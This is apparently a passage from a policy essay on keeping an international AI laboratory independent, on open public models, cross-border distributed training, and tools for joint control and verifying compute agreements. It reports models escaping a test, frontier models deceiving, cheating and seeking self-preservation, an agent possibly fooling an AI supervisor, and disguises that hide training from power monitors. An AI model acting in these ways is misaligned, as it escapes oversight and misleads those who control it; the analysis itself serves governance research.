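Staff remain citizens of their own countries. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents, wherever they worked, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and many Americans in the industry quickly left their jobs. The United States could make a similar rule about work at an AI laboratory in Switzerland. Immunity would protect American researchers from Swiss courts for their official work, but they could still face penalties when they went home.

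The International Criminal Court, a treaty organisation supported by its host, the Netherlands, shows how these pressures can combine. In February 2025 the United States, which has never joined the court, imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and that his bank accounts were frozen. Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the court. The court stayed open, but the United States could put pressure on it without access to its premises. An AI laboratory with thousands of American chips would be more vulnerable to such pressure than the court was.

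### Two laboratories with the same charter

Suppose two international laboratories each have 100,000 chips, with the same charter, staff and mission to share their models with every country. One keeps all its chips in a single country, while the other keeps 20,000 in each of five countries. Suppose also that each host government has a 5 per cent chance each year of closing the site in its country, independently of the others.

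| Chance in one year | All chips in one country | Chips in five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Losing some of the chips | 5% | 23% |
| Losing more than half | 5% | 0.1% |
| Losing all of them | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |

On average both laboratories lose 5 per cent of their chips. The one with five sites suffers more disruptions, because it deals with five governments, but it almost always keeps enough chips to continue. It can also bargain better, because everyone involved would know that closing one of its sites would hurt it far less than closing the other laboratory's only site.

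However, spreading the chips across distant sites makes it harder to train a single model. If every site also holds a full copy of the weights, the annual chance that some government seizes a copy rises from 5 to 23 per cent, unless technical protections prevent it.

The calculation also assumes that the five governments act independently. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the United States persuades all five to close their sites together, the chance of losing all five sites rises from 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 100. Two or three countries with different allies might therefore give more protection than five close American allies.

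Spreading computers across borders protects a laboratory only if its charter does not place the whole organisation under a single government's legal authority. Lutnick addressed his order to a company, and it applied to foreign users anywhere in the world. If both laboratories were American companies, the one with chips in five countries would have had to obey too.

### Conditions for independence

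The conditions a laboratory must meet depend partly on its work. An organisation that publishes reports can move to another city and take its equipment with it, but a laboratory that trains frontier models cannot move its data centre. Five conditions matter most for this kind of laboratory.

1. No single government has legal authority over the whole organisation. This is necessary. Without it, one letter can stop everything, wherever the computers are.
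2. The laboratory can continue without its largest site. This too is necessary, because a host can close a building even when it has promised not to.
3. No single government can cut off its chips. This is necessary in the long run, though a stock of chips would give the laboratory a few years to find another supplier.
4. The governments of its researchers' home countries agree to let them work there. This is very helpful, but a laboratory could do without it if no country supplied more than a small part of its essential staff.
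5. Several governments would lose something valuable if it closed, and would be willing to defend it. This is probably necessary, since every other protection depends on somebody enforcing it.

None of these is sufficient alone. Treaty immunity is a means of achieving legal independence, so it is not on the list. There may be other means, such as separate national laboratories that share their work under contract, but immunity is the best tested. Unlike a company charter, it could protect a laboratory from a letter like Lutnick's if its security exception were much narrower than CERN's.

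Legal independence, spare sites and committed defenders would together probably be enough against a hostile host of ordinary size, such as Switzerland or Singapore. They would not be enough against the United States, because American companies design most of the advanced chips that a laboratory outside China could buy. Europe, Japan and South Korea have some power to retaliate through the supply chain, but doing so would be costly. For now, a frontier laboratory outside China can be independent of its host but not of the US government. If the United States and China both wanted it closed, it is hard to think of any arrangement that would save it.

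Safety research requires much less. A laboratory that studied older open-weight models could work with fewer chips and publish its results as it went, so a government would gain little by closing it. Such a laboratory could meet all five conditions years before a frontier laboratory.

### Who could stop an independent laboratory

A serious objection to this independence is that a laboratory no state can stop may be accountable to nobody. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died in the epidemic. American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the UN was immune. A powerful AI could do far more damage, and its victims might live in countries with no seat on the laboratory's council.

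The danger can also be urgent. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to give the US government a way to shut down dangerous AI (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). Five host governments might take weeks to agree on a shutdown that one could order in an afternoon, and a dangerous model would keep running in the meantime because of the same protections that shield a laboratory from political bullying.

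But a laboratory can be independent of its host government and still be bound by law. CERN must waive a staff member's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm CERN's work. CERN must also provide ways to settle private disputes, and its member states can replace its director. An AI laboratory would need all of these safeguards and others, including inspectors with access to its models and either insurance or a fund for victims. The UN's failure in Haiti is an argument for also giving victims an independent tribunal, which can be done without letting the host's ministers run the laboratory.

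The rules for stopping a model matter as much as who stops it. RUSI contrasts two ways for governments to examine frontier models. The EU's AI Act openly lists the powers of the AI Office, which can demand documents, test models and appoint independent experts. Under an American executive order of June 2026, officials use a secret threshold to decide which models to preview. An international laboratory could more easily accept European scrutiny, because it would know in advance what an inspector could ask for and could object if the inspector exceeded those powers.

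One workable compromise would let any host government halt a model at every site for 14 days if it gave its reasons in writing and showed its evidence to the other hosts. A panel of experts from several countries would have to approve any longer halt, and the laboratory could appeal. Under this rule, Lutnick could have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but to extend the halt past 26 June he would have had to persuade a panel that did not work for him. One government could still interrupt the laboratory's work without good reason. A government that did so repeatedly without good evidence could lose the power for a year, but the other hosts would then be relying on its next warning being false too.

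## Public laboratories, open models and training across borders

An organisation can make AI that people in many countries can use with fewer than 100,000 chips. Public and non-profit bodies have built models and safety tools on far smaller budgets than that many chips would require. If they publish a model's weights, a host government can't control the finished model.

### BigScience

BigScience was a research workshop that began in 2021, led by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its members were mostly volunteers, who divided the work into open working groups. *BLOOM* (2022) describes how hundreds of them built a model with 176 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained it for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. BLOOM worked in 46 human languages, and anyone could download it under a licence that forbade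 certain harmful uses.

France's grant of computing time covered one large training run, and there was no permanent body to fund another. In February 2023 Meta released models that were much smaller than BLOOM and did better on common tests, and BLOOM was soon mainly of historical interest. BigScience had shown that researchers from many countries could build a large model together, but it had not shown that they could keep one up to date.

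### Apertus

Apertus, the Swiss public model, is developed by permanent institutions: two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first version in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on text from 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. The developers excluded web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even from older copies of the web.

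CSCS granted the computing time on its Alps supercomputer, where training the larger version used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips. The training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly seven times the limit that MAGIC would have imposed on everyone outside its own laboratory, so a treaty designed to stop dangerous AI would have outlawed Apertus. Leading companies use far more computation. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 75 times as many as Apertus.

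The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026 and can also handle images and audio. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026). Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports over four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's competitiveness.

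Apertus is a clear case of what Hogarth called AI patriotism, because its developers call it sovereign AI and Swiss institutions make all the decisions. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, says that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. CSCS's supercomputer, Alps, runs on American-designed chips.

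### LawZero and a network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern neural networks, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montréal in June 2025. His *Introducing LawZero* cites evidence that frontier models already deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. LawZero began with 15 staff and US$30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

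LawZero wants to build an AI that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could supervise AI agents by estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. LawZero has since produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that the design is safe under stated assumptions (Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026)). The approach suits a small laboratory because the supervisor need not match frontier models at everything. But it must understand what they are doing, and a much more capable agent might be able to make a harmful action look harmless.

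Bengio made LawZero a non-profit to shield its research from market and government pressure, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. But LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, about seven times what donors gave at the start. Two government funders are safer than one, since the laboratory could probably survive if either withdrew. However, LawZero is based in Canada, so a hostile Canadian government could use both funding and law against it. The sum is also small for frontier work. At the price Juijn and colleagues assumed, it would buy fewer than 3,000 of the 200,000 superchips in their plan, with nothing left for staff.

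Before founding LawZero, Bengio proposed in the Journal of Democracy in 2023 a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries to work on defences against rogue AI. He argued that several laboratories would avoid a single point of failure and make it harder for one government to take control. Separate laboratories could also start work without waiting for a treaty like CERN's, but they would duplicate some research and have to agree on how to share findings that an attacker could use. Germany is already paying for work in Montréal, so a German laboratory would be a natural second member.

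### Current AI

Current AI funds other organisations' projects. France, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropic groups set it up at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to create "public goods" in AI, as Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, Current AI aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years, including the first $400 million. One of its priorities is wider access to locally relevant data in fields such as healthcare. Such access could be more useful to Kenya than another general chatbot, because companies have little commercial reason to collect medical data in Kenyan languages.

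Even if Current AI reached its target, it would have $500 million a year, less than a thousandth of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026. Like RAISE, it depends partly on gifts from companies whose dominance it might otherwise reduce.

| | BigScience | Apertus | LawZero | Current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Researchers in working groups | Swiss universities and CSCS | The non-profit's leaders | The foundation's leaders |
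| Who pays and owns? | France paid for the computing time | Mainly the Swiss public | Donors, then also Canada and Germany | France, companies and philanthropies |
| Who gets the results? | Anyone who accepts the licence | Everyone | Everyone, if it keeps to its stated aim | Everyone, if it keeps to its stated aim |
| Whose law can stop it? | France's, which covered the computer | Switzerland's | Canada's | Mainly that of the countries where its grant recipients work |

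BigScience came closest to shared control, though it gave that control to researchers rather than countries. Apertus has the strongest record of sharing its results. None of these bodies gives governments a right to vote on what it builds next.

### What an open model leaves closed

"Open" can refer to three different things, and a developer can offer one without the others.

- **Open weights** let anyone run the model and adapt it.
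- **Open data and code** let others check what went into the model, and rebuild it if its developer stops work.
- **Open decision-making** gives outsiders a say in what the next model will do.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Few models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition requires. Apertus does publish its data recipe and code, but repeating its main training run would take about 6 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $12 million, which most governments but few universities could afford.

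Downloadable weights fit the definition of a global public good well, but the computing capacity needed to run them does not. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of capacity. Once the company released the weights, users with enough chips of their own no longer had to compete for Moonshot's, but a clinic in Nairobi would still have to rent capacity or use a smaller model. This barrier falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

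The supply of new models is much less secure, because a company can decide for business reasons not to release the weights of its next model, even if no government forbids it. Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes some of the most widely used open-weight models, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. It had also kept earlier Max models closed, selling access to its best model while giving away many others.

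### How close open models come

By one measure, the best open models are about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

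Other measures give longer gaps. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. All these figures leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

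Most of the leading open models come from China. The 2026 entries in Lambert's timeline include Kimi K3 and three versions of GLM, made by the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai respectively. Krywko explains that giving away weights can make commercial sense for a company like Moonshot because other companies can run the model on their own computers. It can then spread much further than Moonshot's chips would allow and compete with American models whose weights are private. This reason for openness would be weaker if Moonshot had enough chips to serve everyone itself.

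The best open models therefore come from companies that have no duty to keep providing them, while Apertus serves a public purpose but performs less well. A public laboratory could help by accepting a legal obligation to release its models. These would be valuable even if they were a year behind, because users could make plans knowing that the supply would not suddenly end.

### Misuse of open models

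A developer also cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but Z.ai cannot switch off the copies of GLM that other people hold. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Even if a developer adds safeguards, users who have the weights can remove those safeguards through further training.

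Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A supervisor like LawZero's would not help against such attacks, because an attacker running a downloaded model would leave it out.

One reply is that restrictions come too late. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are right to regard the spread of these abilities as irreversible and to tell organisations to prepare. Restrictions do come too late for models already on the internet, but that is a poor argument for releasing the next one, which may be able to do things that no downloadable model can.

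A more convincing reply is that open models lag behind closed ones. If closed models gain a hacking skill six months before open ones, software companies can use that time to find and fix their own flaws. Openness then carries less risk if the fixes reach users quickly, which had not happened in the Firefox case. The argument is weaker for biology, where a new vaccine usually takes much longer to reach people than a software update.

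A public laboratory can limit the danger by considering what a release would give attackers that they do not already have. Apertus gives them almost nothing new. A laboratory closer to the frontier could offer only supervised access until independent testers found that its model was no more dangerous than those already in circulation. The drawback is that other countries would have to depend on the laboratory's servers, and on its host country's law, for its most capable models.

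### Why training needs fast connections

Publicly funded chips are scattered across many countries, and a shared laboratory would have to use them together, which is difficult with ordinary training. Each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their changes so that they all start the next step with the same weights. As Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, this happens several times a second, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips waiting.

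Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example of training a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In the example, each participant has a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each parameter's change takes 32 bits and the data travels both ways, so one exchange takes 2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million seconds, or about eight days. The whole run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so communication alone would take over 5,000 years.

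In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which greatly reduces the number of exchanges.

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. The sites send one another the total change in their weights over those steps.
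4. They average the changes and use the result to update the shared model, usually continuing partly in the direction of earlier updates.
5. Every site takes the updated model and begins again.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that training with this method on eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. Sites can reduce communication further by rounding each change to 4 bits instead of 32. The table applies both reductions to Epoch AI's example and adds a faster connection of the kind that links research centres. It excludes the time spent on training itself.

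| Connection | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, with 4-bit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home internet, 60 megabits per second | 5,300 years | 11 years | 16 months |
| Research centres, 10 gigabits per second | 32 years | 23 days | 3 days |

Communication would no longer be the main obstacle for a handful of national data centres with good connections. Quality does suffer, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. By the same rule, five sites would need about 1.4 times as much compute as one to reach the same quality.

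### The largest distributed runs

Small companies have already trained models across borders. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model across three countries on two continents and kept the chips busy 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Their company, Prime Intellect, later trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising.

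According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations by the end of 2025, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest frontier models. In March 2026 Covenant AI completed a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The model was bigger than earlier ones, but at the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the earlier range. Epoch AI calculates that distributed runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will last that long, because volunteers and small companies would have to find enormous numbers of chips.

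Large companies have a different reason to spread training across sites, which is to get more power than any one place could easily supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such runs, where one company controls every site, from community projects that nobody controls. An international laboratory would fall between them, with a few large sites under several governments.

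### What five countries could train together

Suppose five countries each devoted a supercomputer the size of Alps to one model for 90 days. At the speed Hernández-Cano and colleagues achieved, the machines would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. After the loss from using five sites, the effective total would be about 6.5 × 10²⁵, nearly ten times Apertus's total but about an eighth of Grok 4's. The countries could build a much better public model than any of them could build alone, but it would not reach the frontier. They would also have to stop most other work on those machines, and Schulthess says Alps has been fully booked since it opened.

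Pooling would make a laboratory less dependent on its hosts. A laboratory with chips in five countries could still train a single model on all of them. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo still works well when some chips drop out during training, so a government that closed one site would slow the run without ending it. It may also be possible to stop a host from seizing a complete copy of the weights. The company Pluralis Research has trained models of about 8 billion parameters with a different method, in which each participant holds only part of the model. The laboratory would need to keep a spare copy of each part at another site in case it lost one.

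Distributed training would not help if Washington refused to license new chips, or if one country's law covered the whole organisation.

### Harder agreements to enforce

The same methods could help a developer break an international agreement. Most proposed limits assume that a very large training run needs a very large data centre, which inspectors can find. With DiLoCo, a developer could divide a forbidden run among smaller sites, some of them in countries that had not signed the agreement.

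How serious this is depends on the limit. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to study proteins, performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network of that speed could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. This is 20 times MAGIC's proposed limit, so volunteers might break that limit without any large data centre. It is only a fiftieth of the 10²⁷ limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, which would be much harder for a secret network to reach. But each time an authority lowered its limit to keep up with better algorithms, a larger number of scattered networks could exceed it.

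An international laboratory could at least make its own training easy to check by registering every site and reporting the combined total. A developer that wanted to cheat would do neither, so inspectors would need ways to find undeclared chips and training runs.

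## Technologies for joint control and for checking agreements

Even if a joint laboratory reports its training honestly, its members have to trust one another with the finished model. Tools for joint control would stop any one member from running or copying the model alone. Agreements to limit AI also need tools to verify compliance. Both kinds of tool mostly work through chips, which outsiders can detect, count and withhold, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

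### Splitting a key among nine countries

Encryption makes a model's weights useless to anyone without the key, a secret number. The members of a project could share control of the weights by dividing the key among themselves. Forethought's plan for an AGI project with nine founding countries would, "if technically feasible", require six of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

The mathematics for splitting a key among countries has been available since 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method. In a toy version with nine countries, suppose the key is 7 and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Whoever sets up the system writes the formula 7 + 4x + 2x² + 9x³ + x⁴ + 3x⁵, choosing every coefficient except the 7 at random. The first country gets the formula's value at x = 1, the second its value at x = 2, and so on. The nine shares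 are 4, 9, 1, 10, 4, 7, 8, 2 and 9.

Six points fix a curve of this type, so any six countries can recover the key. For the first six, the calculation is:

6×4 − 15×9 + 20×1 − 15×10 + 6×4 − 7 = −224

This is 7 more than −231, a multiple of 11, so the key is 7. If the sixth country refuses to take part, the other five know only that the total is −217 minus some number from 0 to 10. Each of those 11 numbers gives a different key, so the five have learned nothing about which key is right. Real keys have dozens of digits, but the method is the same. The internet's address system already uses a similar arrangement, in which any five of seven people from different countries can restore the backup of its master key.

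Forethought's threshold would let six smaller countries unlock a model without the United States, even though they could never win a vote to release it. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States, which would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement. The members could instead encrypt the weights twice, with one key that the United States holds alone and another that any five of the other eight members can assemble.

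A split key protects the stored file from thieves and from any group of members too small to unlock it. It does much less once the model is running, because the chips need unencrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. If American officials copied the weights from a data centre in Virginia while the model was in use, the other eight countries could no longer use their key shares to stop the United States from running the model.

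### Secure chips

Secure chips are meant to close this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the data centre's staff cannot read. It also signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and the members release the key only if the statement matches what they approved. Companies already sell this as confidential computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such methods are fast but require users to trust the company that made the hardware.

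Users must also trust whoever physically holds the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's equivalent protection. A government hosting the machines would have far more money and as much time with them as it wanted.

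A stronger design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing, to monitor everything that goes in and out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this design is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. For now, secure chips can keep model weights from a curious technician or a hacker, but probably not from a determined host state.

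### Shared off-switches

An off-switch lets members stop a model that is already running. The simplest kind cuts the power to a building, but the host can post soldiers to block access. A better kind makes chips stop working unless they receive a new digital licence, signed by the members, every few weeks. A host that cut the connection would eventually shut down its own machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let an executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. No group of governments has such a switch yet.

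Requiring more countries to press the switch together makes a wrongful stop much less likely, but they take longer to agree in an emergency. Suppose each of nine founders has a 2 per cent chance each year of using the switch wrongly, through panic, pressure or a hacked system, and that their mistakes are independent. If any one founder can stop the project, the chance of a wrongful stop is about 17 per cent a year. If three must act together, it falls to about 0.06 per cent.

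An off-switch cannot disable weights that someone has already copied to other chips. Joint control is therefore better at stopping a member from secretly misusing the model than at stopping a host that is prepared to break the agreement openly. Even with such a host, it might give the other members some warning, because the host would have to tamper with the hardware before it could take the model.

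### What inspectors would have to show

Checking an agreement means showing that the declared work was what its operator claimed, and that nobody did undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the methods that rely on people could be used with little preparation. An operator could probably get round the technical ones until there is much more research.

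| Method | In use | Demonstrated | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Nvidia's tracking software | Location by signal delay on H100 chips | A chip register run by several rival states |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits by American export officials | Remote cameras, at nuclear sites | Permanent international inspectors |
| Measuring power | Ordinary electricity meters | Recognising training on a single chip | Trusted meters across a whole data centre |
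| Proving what a chip did | Signed statements from secure chips | Cryptographic proofs, at high cost | A trusted record of all of a cluster's traffic |

### Counting and locating chips

A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. They warn that a smuggler could distort the timing with unusually slow or fast connections, or take over one of the servers. The method also can't locate a chip that is still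 in its box.

In November 2026 Nvidia told newer cloud companies outside the United States that they must use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), or about half a per cent of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips. It supports audits by the US Commerce Department (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026), so the most advanced verification tool in use enforces one country's export controls. The same measurements could support an international agreement, but only if other governments could run some of the servers and see the results.

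The chip industry has not been fully frank about whether exported chips can be tracked. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check where these chips are. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's own representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

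Another method needs almost no technology. Inspectors pick a serial number at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver that chip to a nearby embassy. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be a small burden, since one American computing centre already replaces about 0.45 per cent of its chips each year because of faults.

### Visits and power meters

Avellar and Grunewald rate visits to data centres as established and highly effective, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The indictment alleges that inspectors were shown dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant. Inspectors should therefore arrive with little warning and switch the machines on. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points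 out that the bill would require only "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

A visit can confirm that the chips are there but reveals little about what they are computing. Measuring their electricity use reveals more, because training draws power in a distinctive rhythm. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of data, their software could tell training from ordinary use of a model and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. The software detected training under three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth disguise hid small training updates among ordinary use, and the software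 detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule designed for that disguise raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded only the permitted work and treated anything else as suspicious, because an inspector cannot anticipate every way of hiding prohibited work. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

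The system's weak point is its recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the system completely missed the best-hidden training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would have to watch the operator closely while making the recording, and later test the alarm with known violations. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, so the result is little evidence yet of how the system would perform in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

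Monitoring of whole data centres has been tested only in simulations. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of metering still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also at least roughly doubled the compute needed. If the simulations are right, a simple power meter could make cheating expensive even where it could not rule it out.

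Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing a chip has done, because an operator can vary the energy each operation takes. In another paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of a chip's declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still equal the full declared capacity of 5,900 chips.

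### Proving what a chip did

Ideally, a developer would prove, without showing anyone its model, that it had run only approved work. A zero-knowledge proof does this mathematically, by showing that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping the inputs secret. Nobody has to trust the chip's maker, but such proofs take too much computation for routine use on large models.

Re-running a sample of the work takes less computing power. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it cannot change them later unnoticed. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat the training on computers that both sides guard. If a twentieth of the record is false, checking 60 intervals gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsehood. Baker and colleagues list these jointly guarded computers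 among the things still to be built.

An accurate record of one training run does not rule out other, unrecorded work on the same chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all data entering and leaving a group of chips, but the gateway is only a schematic design.

Governments would not have to wait for these inventions. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they could insist that the chips stay switched off, as the draft treaty on superintelligence provides. These substitutes are more intrusive and burdensome for the inspected country, so better technology would mainly let governments give up less.

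### Whether better tools would bring agreement

Baker and colleagues argue that a government won't limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. They think a serious incident could make governments want an agreement quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did with nuclear weapons, and that those governments would then have to use whatever tools already existed. Gan's example of a pause supports their argument, since cheaper monitoring kept the agreement worthwhile for longer.

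The history of arms control gives the argument some support. In the talks before the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1972, states agreed to ban biological weapons but made no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Governments can evidently sign an agreement that they have no way to verify, but they have less reason to rely on it.

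Falling compute needs are the most serious technical objection to compute limits. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations is fairly easy to police because exceeding it takes a huge number of chips, but a violator could reach MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ in about ten months with only 100 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an authority would have to lower its limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

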